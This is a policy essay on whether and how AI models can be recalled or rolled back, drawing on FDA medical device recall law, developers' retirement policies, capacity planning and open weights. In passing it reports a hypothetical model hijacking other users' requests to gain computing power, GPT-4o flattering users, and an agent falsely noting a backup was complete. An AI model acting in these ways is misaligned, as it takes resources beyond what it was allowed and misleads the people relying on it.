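Several governments have restricted access to AI services without using an AI-specific law. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT under privacy law at the end of March 2023. OpenAI closed the service to Italian users and reopened it about four weeks later, after adding privacy information and age checks. The same authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app the next month. In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok over sexualised images.

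A national block is a crude restriction because it leaves the faulty model running in other countries and removes harmless uses along with harmful ones. Still, the Italian case is evidence that a regulator can get a developer to make changes quickly if the developer wants its users back.

### Whether a power matters if nobody uses it

The FDA's supporters could argue that firms recall devices voluntarily because they know the agency could force them to, so the lack of orders since 1992 is a sign of success. The Gray Sheet's *DEVICE CEASE DISTRIBUTION/NOTIFICATION ORDER PROCEDURES ALLOW FOR 11th-HOUR NEGOTIATIONS*, a trade report on the final rule, points out that firms can negotiate informally with the FDA before it issues an order, which leaves room for this kind of pressure. A recall that came out of such talks would go into the database as voluntary, as iRhythm's did after its inspection.

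But firms had reasons to recall products long before Congress passed section 518(e) in 1990. The FDA published guidelines on voluntary recalls in 1978, and it could already ask the courts to seize products. Firms also fear lawsuits, and hospitals may stop buying from a manufacturer that hides faults. These pressures have existed alongside the FDA's power to order recalls for decades, so we can't tell from the recall figures how much that power adds.

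The record of AI developers is a better test in one respect, because for the most part nobody has had the power to order them to recall a model. OpenAI and Anthropic reversed their faulty changes while customers were complaining loudly. The restrictions on Grok's image editor came more slowly, and under pressure from regulators. Its customers were getting the images they had asked for, and many of the people shown in them were not customers.

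A reserve power to order a rollback therefore seems most useful for faults that customers either can't see or don't mind. Commercial pressure may be enough to make a developer roll back a chatbot that gives annoying answers, but it is much less effective when a model helps some users to harm other people.

Even then, a power may weaken if the regulator never uses it. The usual example is the breathing machines made by Philips Respironics. The company recalled more than 15 million of them in 2021, but many patients did not hear about the recall for years, according to the think tank CEPR. By January 2024 the FDA had received 561 reports of deaths linked to the machines, though such reports don't prove that the machines were the cause. A federal court later ordered the company to improve safety, but CEPR writes that the company had paid no fine. The case led two senators to ask for GAO's audit,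 according to ProPublica. An FDA order in 2021 might not have prevented many injuries, since the company was already recalling the machines, but it would have given the agency control over how the company notified patients.

### The case against a recall power for models

The most serious objection to letting governments order a recall is political misuse. Chatbots answer questions about elections, wars and government officials, so a president or minister could call a politically awkward model unsafe and have it withdrawn. Officials have no similar motive to recall a wheelchair lift. Critics have reason to worry about the suspension of Fable 5, because accounts of the government's reasons conflict and outsiders cannot judge whether the order was justified.

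The same case also weakens the objection, because the United States had no recall law for models and the government still took one away from every user. A dedicated law could require a defined danger, published reasons and a prompt hearing, much as Part 810 and the EU device regulation do. It could also state that a model's political opinions are never grounds for a recall, and make each order expire after a few weeks unless a court renews it. The law would help only if the government used it instead of vaguer powers, and a determined government might not.

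Others worry about people who depend on a model, as some users did on GPT-4o. A sudden recall could do even more damage to a hospital or company that had built its software around one version. Device law sensibly addresses this problem by limiting the removal of devices from hospitals. A similar rule for models would push regulators to block one dangerous use or order a rollback rather than shut down a whole service.

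If a developer could avoid a recall by pointing to users who depend on its model, the most popular models would be the hardest to withdraw, even though their faults affect the most people. The regulator should compare the harm of withdrawing a model with the harm of leaving it in use, as it does for devices, and developers should have to keep a usable substitute available.

### Whether regulators have the expertise

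A regulator that doesn't understand a model could recall a safe one or overlook a dangerous one. The FDA's recent staffing problems support this concern. Besides the cuts to its main group of AI scientists, the agency lost about a third of the roughly 30 staff at its Digital Health Center of Excellence, which wrote policy on AI devices, according to the Reuters investigation in Tuoi Tre News. Two former employees said the workload of some device reviewers had nearly doubled. Even before the cuts, the agency had struggled to recruit computer scientists because many could earn more in the private sector.

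The staff losses at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were mostly among people who assessed devices before sale, but the recall staff are short of help too, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that they lost a planned contractor in 2025. The agency had finished a workforce plan for 2023 to 2027, which officials now consider obsolete. MedTech Dive reports that the health department planned to cut about 3,500 FDA workers. Officials told GAO that new legal powers might be of no use without the staff to exercise them.

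Kim goes further and suggests moving medical AI out of device regulation, perhaps into a new FDA centre with its own specialists. Congress told the FDA to report on whether the agency needs new powers to monitor AI devices after deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. Some participants in the debate think the existing powers are enough.

A regulator's lack of expertise is a stronger argument against some powers than others. To prove that a model's weights caused a harm, a regulator would need specialists, computing power and access to the developer's systems. It would need much less to check that a jailbreak works, order the developer to block the dangerous use for two weeks, and require evidence of a repair before the block ends. FDA officials similarly told GAO that some new powers over devices could save staff time, because the agency now spends so much time negotiating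 with firms over the wording of recall letters.

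## What must be ready before a model can be rolled back

A regulator can order a rollback quickly, but the developer can't carry it out if it has deleted the old version or has no computers free to run it. Medical device firms prepare for recalls from the day a product goes on sale, partly because US rules require them to. Model developers have made some similar preparations, mostly to manage the planned retirement of old models.

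### How a device firm finds every copy

Most medical devices sold in the United States carry a unique device identifier, a code that identifies the manufacturer and the version or model, often with a serial or lot number. Standalone software shows the code when it starts or in a menu. If a fault affects only one version of a heart-scan program, a hospital can check on screen whether it has that version. Chen and colleagues relay a suggestion that these codes could speed up recalls like the one of Philips' breathing machines.

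The firm also needs a list of customers. Its recall strategy sets the recall's depth, which FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2022) defines as how far down the distribution chain the recall extends. A recall that stops at wholesalers does not reach patients who have the device at home.

After sending its notices, the firm checks that customers received them and acted. FindLaw's *Recall strategy* lists five levels of checking. At Level A the firm contacts every customer, at Level B more than 10 percent of them, at Level C 10 percent, at Level D 2 percent, and at Level E none. In its progress reports, the firm tells the FDA how many customers it notified, how many did and did not answer, and how many products each customer returned or corrected, according to CustomsMobile's *21 CFR 7.53*, a copy of the regulation. The firm keeps reporting until the FDA formally terminates the recall.

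FDA's *Monitoring and Auditing Recall Effectiveness*, part of an older procedures manual, acknowledges that a firm may be unable to do these checks when a recall reaches individual consumers. The developer of a hosted model mainly has to check its own servers, but it also has to reach businesses that have built products on the model, including those that buy access through another company.

### Updates that the FDA authorises in advance

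A predetermined change control plan, like UpDoc's, lets a manufacturer release specified updates without a new FDA submission for each one. Healthcare Dive gives the example of a monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Under a plan, the manufacturer could retrain the model to reduce false alarms, but could not make it predict instability, because the earlier version had no such function.

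FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts: a description of each change, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The manufacturer must set the pass mark for each test beforehand. Releasing an update that fails would deviate from the plan, which generally makes the device unlawful to sell.

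The guidance covers monitoring mostly through a list of questions. The FDA asks how the manufacturer will track adverse events for each update, notice worse results in particular groups of patients, and record misdiagnoses that don't qualify as adverse events. It also asks whether there will be criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version, "if applicable". The guidance isn't binding and not every question applies to every device, so a manufacturer may be able to get a plan authorised without a rollback procedure. The FDA recommends that public summaries cover the planned changes, the tests and how users will hear about updates, but it doesn't list rollback, so outsiders can't count how many devices have a procedure for it.

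The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025). The guidance covers all three main routes to market (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

Model developers could copy two features of these plans. First, the pass mark is set before anyone has seen the results, which makes a bad result harder to explain away. Second, when a manufacturer uses an updated device as the predicate for a new product, it must compare the product with the version the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan. This prevents a long series of small updates from lowering the standard.

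### The "Deployment corrections" proposal

In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues set out what developers should prepare in case a model proves dangerous after release. They list five kinds of correction: blocking or approving particular users, limiting how much people can use the model, removing a capability or feature, prohibiting certain uses, and shutting the model down. They treat rollback mainly as a fallback for customers who lose access to the current model, rather than as a separate kind of correction. Other fallbacks include ordinary software and human staff. They say developers should agree on these fallbacks with customers in advance, especially customers such as emergency services.

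The proposal also specifies who can shut a model down. In one hypothetical case, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 am to get more computing power. Once customers mark more than 3 percent of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential users. By 5 am the security team has concluded that somebody has hacked the service. The chief executive is asleep, so the team leader follows written instructions and shuts the model down without asking anyone.

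The plot is far-fetched, but its staffing problem is plausible, since xAI's faulty Grok update went live at about 11 pm and ran for 16 hours. The 3 percent limit is less convincing, because it would have missed OpenAI's GPT-4o update, which flattered users and tended to get good ratings from them. An automatic trigger needs some measure of quality besides customer satisfaction.

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) restates the proposal and stresses that corrections depend on continuous logging and thresholds set in advance. Since then, companies have most visibly adopted its contractual part. O'Brien and colleagues wanted customers to accept in advance that a developer might restrict a model. OpenAI now reserves the right to retire models at shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. Microsoft, which resells models through its cloud service, can carry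 out an "emergency retirement" over security or compliance problems. Neither policy specifies who can make that decision outside working hours.

### Finding the faulty part

A developer first has to work out which part of the system to roll back. This requires a log of every change and a configuration number on each answer that identifies the exact weights, system prompt, filters, router and server software that produced it. Engineers can then replay a bad request, restoring one old part each time, until the answer improves.

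This method fails if two changes cause trouble only in combination, as OpenAI suspected of its April 2025 update, or if the fault comes and goes, as Anthropic's compiler bug did. Privacy rules may also prevent engineers from seeing the requests that went wrong. In these cases the developer can restore the whole configuration from a date before the complaints began, if it kept a copy, but it would lose every useful change made since then, including security fixes.

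Some of the configuration belongs to customers. OpenAI scheduled its feature for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026 and told customers to move their prompts into their own code. A developer rolling back a model can restore its own system prompt, but it cannot change the prompts customers wrote for the newer model.

### Choosing a version to return to

The old version must still exist, and developers differ in what they promise to keep. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, said this went beyond anything he had seen from other labs. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through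 the full process that came with these commitments, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. OpenAI's retirement policy contains no such promise, but it says some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a model's shutdown date, so OpenAI must keep at least some old weights.

To serve an old model again, a developer needs its stored weights, compatible server software, the matching settings and engineers who remember how the model behaved. Keeping a model in service preserves all of this, but Anthropic says the cost and complexity of doing so grow roughly in line with the number of models. How long companies keep old versions running therefore matters. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and AWS's *Model lifecycle*, the policy for Amazon's Bedrock service, give minimum notice periods before retiring a model, as do OpenAI and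 Microsoft.

| Company | Minimum notice before retirement | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for most models, 3 months for specialised ones, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Safety or compliance |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | None listed |
| Microsoft | 60 days, or 30 days for previews | Security or compliance |
| AWS, models launched since 7 September 2026 | 6 months for most, 45 days for the rest | One OpenAI model follows OpenAI's terms |

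Actual notice can be shorter than the policy suggests. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop serving GPT-4o to software developers on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, half the stated minimum for a generally available model, and OpenAI gives no reason. A notice period also does not protect against a sudden suspension, such as that of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic now lists as active again.

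Next, the developer has to decide whether the old version is good enough to restore. Passing its tests at launch is weak evidence, because attackers have had months to find new ways around its safeguards. Any they have found add to the earlier version's harm in the rule for choosing between reverting and waiting. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, criminals use a leaked model to write attacks that get past a rival company's filters. The rival removes its model, and industry and regulators discuss whether other companies' models are vulnerable too.

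One remedy is to run the old weights behind the current filters on up-to-date server software. Microsoft similarly keeps a model's weights fixed in ordinary service while it patches the software that runs them. But the old weights may never have run with the new filters, so the developer should test the combination before it has to roll back. It should also check that the old version can handle current requests, because a version with a smaller context window will reject long documents that customers now send.

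### Finding the computing capacity

The old version needs servers, and most of the developer's servers are running the new one. Suppose a service needs 1,000 servers at peak and has 50 spare, and the old version would need 1,250 for the same traffic. If the developer switched all 1,050 servers to the old version, the service could handle only 84 percent of requests at peak.

A gradual switch does not solve this. Each server handles less traffic after it switches, so the spare capacity runs out when 250 servers have switched and the old version is handling 20 percent of requests. To move more requests to the old version, the developer would have to find up to 200 more servers, limit how much each customer can use, or send some requests to a smaller model. Before an emergency, it should choose among these options and identify the customers who must not lose service.

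Cloud customers have their own capacity problems. Microsoft warns that an old and a new version may not be available in the same region. Its government cloud typically offers one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives, so after 30 days a customer may have no earlier version to return to. On Bedrock, customers can't reserve new capacity for a model that AWS has scheduled for retirement, and they may lose access after 15 days without using it. A hospital that kept such a model only as a backup could lose access to it unless it sent the model a few requests every week.

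### Moving the traffic

A developer would normally send a small share of requests to the old version, check the results, and increase the share in stages. This requires a router that can split traffic by percentage and reverse the split quickly. If a fault could kill someone, the developer should block the dangerous use before moving traffic, because a careful rollback can take a day, as OpenAI's did in April 2025.

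A rollback usually fails because someone misses a channel through which the model is still available. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but business customers could use it inside custom chatbots until 3 April. Microsoft replaced the August 2024 version with GPT-5.1 in standard deployments on 31 March, while OpenAI still offered that version through its own service for software developers in December. These dates were planned, and staggering them did no obvious harm. In an emergency, someone would have to find and close every channel.

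Resellers make rollback harder. Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google's cloud service set their own retirement dates for Claude models. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers require any partner holding a copy of the weights to comply with their corrections. Besides a contract, the developer needs a contact at the partner who answers at night and a log showing that the partner's servers have rolled back the model.

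#### Customers who chose a fixed version

Some customers pin their software to a model snapshot they have already tested. Pinning protects them from a bad update, but it also keeps them on the pinned snapshot if that one is faulty. Microsoft lets customers with standard deployments choose whether to upgrade automatically when a new default appears, only when their current model is retired, or never. Under the last option, their service stops when the model is retired.

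A developer could keep serving a faulty version to customers who pinned it, redirect their requests to another version, or refuse those requests. If the fault only makes answers slightly worse, a warning and a deadline for switching are enough. Refusing requests is better than silently redirecting them when the fault is dangerous, because a customer may have checked their product's safety only with the pinned version. Customers can reduce the disruption from a refusal or redirect by choosing and testing a fallback in advance. They can also keep the model's name in one setting, so they don't have to search all their code to switch.

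#### Agents in the middle of a job

An AI agent may work on a task for days and keep notes for itself. Rolling back the model does not correct those notes. Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new database, and the faulty version wrongly records in its notes that the backup is complete. After the developer rolls back the model, the older version relies on that note and deletes the original records.

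Before rolling back a model that runs agents, the developer needs a way to pause them, checkpoints that record which model version produced them, and a list of every outside action each agent has taken. The developer can then restart each job from the last checkpoint before the faulty version arrived. A restarted agent may repeat an action, such as paying an invoice, so someone has to compare the list of actions with the checkpoint before the work resumes.

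### Telling customers and checking the result

Anthropic emails customers who are using a model it plans to retire, but only those on its own service. It tells cloud customers to check their platform's dates. It also lets customers download a record of their usage by model, and OpenAI publishes shutdown dates in a form that software can read. These tools suit retirements planned months ahead. For emergencies, O'Brien and colleagues propose that developers contact safety-critical customers first, then other businesses, then individual subscribers. The developer should ask the safety-critical customers to confirm that they have acted, then count and phone those who do not answer.

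A notice should identify the faulty version, the dates and the kinds of answer affected, so that customers can decide whether to recheck their work. A statement such as "We have improved reliability" doesn't give them enough information to decide.

The developer then has to confirm that the fault has gone, which can take hundreds of tests. In August 2025 Anthropic's routing error initially affected about 0.8 percent of requests to one model. A random sample of 100 requests would have had a 45 percent chance of missing it. To have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one misrouted request, engineers would have needed a sample of about 570, assuming they could recognise a misrouted request. The sample should also come from every region and reseller, because a fix can work on one platform before it has reached another.

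Someone who did not carry out the rollback should decide when to close the incident. O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing, ideally with outside experts, before a developer restores a withdrawn model. If the model could cause a catastrophe, they want an "extremely high bar" for restoring it. They also warn that promises of minimum uptime could push a developer to restore a dangerous model too soon, so contracts should include an exception.

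### Repairing past answers

The FDA asks manufacturers with change control plans whether they will rerun old patient data on an updated model, and whether they will tell people about clinically meaningful differences in the results. Philips similarly offered to reprocess old heart recordings.

Even if a chatbot developer has deleted the conversations, customers could still identify the answers a faulty version wrote, provided the developer sent them the configuration number with each answer. A law firm, for example, could search its own files for that number. The FDA similarly asks device manufacturers how users will see the version when they review a device's results.

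Few customers would recheck everything, so they should start with answers that someone is still relying on, such as a drug dose or a piece of code in use. If an agent has sent a wrong payment or deleted a file, a better answer won't fix the damage, and the developer needs a process for refunds and recovery.

### When people have downloaded the weights

None of these steps works for models whose weights the developer has published. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their proposal because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". Google's experience with Gemma, its family of open models, shows the problem.

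In autumn 2025 Google's Gemma model generated a false claim that US Senator Marsha Blackburn had been accused of rape, along with fake links to news stories. Google said on 1 November that people who were not software developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, its tool for developers, and that it had never intended Gemma to be used this way (TechRadar, *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model after a U.S. Senator's encounter*). Google removed Gemma from AI Studio but kept it available to developers through its programming interface (Android Authority, *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet*, 2025).

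Blackburn (2025) replied in a letter of 19 November that closing one website had not contained the model, because developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications. She said more than 200 million people had downloaded it, but that figure probably counts downloads, and one person can download a model many times. She was right that copies remained in use, but her own demand, that Google shut its models down until it could control them, would not have reached those copies either.

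Google restricted one channel. This may have been a reasonable response to the misuse Google described, since it stopped casual users from treating a developer's tool as a source of facts. But it did not help people using third-party applications built on Gemma, who might not know which model they were using.

A developer can still do several useful things after publishing weights:

- It can post a warning where people download the model, and contact anyone who registered. A required registration would create something like a device firm's customer list, though some users would object to the loss of anonymity.
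- It can release corrected weights or an extra filter. Careful users will install them. People who have trained their own variants will have to repeat that work on the new version, and many won't.
- It can ask hosting sites to remove or label the faulty version and its variants, which reduces new downloads.
- It can ask cloud companies for help. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large deployments run on rented computers, so a cloud company could identify a customer running a dangerous model and shut it down.

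These measures work best on people who want to avoid harm. A criminal with a saved copy of the weights and a few good computers can ignore them all. The closest device equivalent is a faulty implant that surgeons leave in place, where the correction is to warn doctors and monitor patients. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore assume it can never withdraw them.

### A rollback drill for an outside auditor

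A developer may have all of this on paper and still find in an emergency that the old weights will not load. The best way to find such problems earlier is to practise a rollback with an outsider watching. The following is a suggested design for that exercise.

The auditor chooses a date within a three-month window and picks one part of the system, such as the router or a filter. The only engineer who knows the plan inserts a harmless fault there, for example one that adds an odd word to 1 percent of answers. The fault affects only staff and volunteer accounts, including some at each reseller and some pinned to a snapshot. The emergency team gets a complaint but isn't told which part is faulty. A few agents should be halfway through long test jobs.

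The developer needs to test capacity separately, because a test on a few thousand accounts can't show whether the old version could serve everyone. If its privacy rules allow, the developer can copy all its peak traffic to the old version and discard the answers. This test costs money and ties up servers, so running it once a year may be enough.

| Measurement | What to record |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Minutes from the complaint to identifying the faulty part |
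| Decision | Minutes until someone authorises the rollback, and that person's role |
| Capacity | Share of peak traffic the old version handles at normal speed |
| Traffic | Time to move 50, 90 and 100 percent of requests, for each region and reseller |
| Old version | Results on current safety tests, including recent jailbreaks |
| Customers | Numbers notified, confirmed and silent |
| Remaining fault | Faulty answers in a random sample, with the sample size |
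| Agents | Jobs paused, resumed and lost, and any action repeated |
| Past answers | Share of the planted faulty answers that the team finds |

The customer row borrows from the FDA's progress reports, which count a customer's failure to reply as a result. To check whether the fault remains, the auditor should send requests from accounts the developer can't identify. If the fault still affected 1 percent of answers, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing no odd word in the answers to 300 random requests.

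The auditor should get the original server logs, because a summary written by the team under test may leave out embarrassing details. The developer could publish the times and the failures while withholding details that would help an attacker.

A company can also get better at drills without getting better at handling emergencies. Everyone in a drill knows that the planted fault is harmless and that the rollback will cost no revenue, so they will decide faster than they would in a real emergency. The technical measurements are harder to fake, but they go out of date, so the developer should repeat the drill whenever it adds a reseller or makes a major change to how it serves its models.
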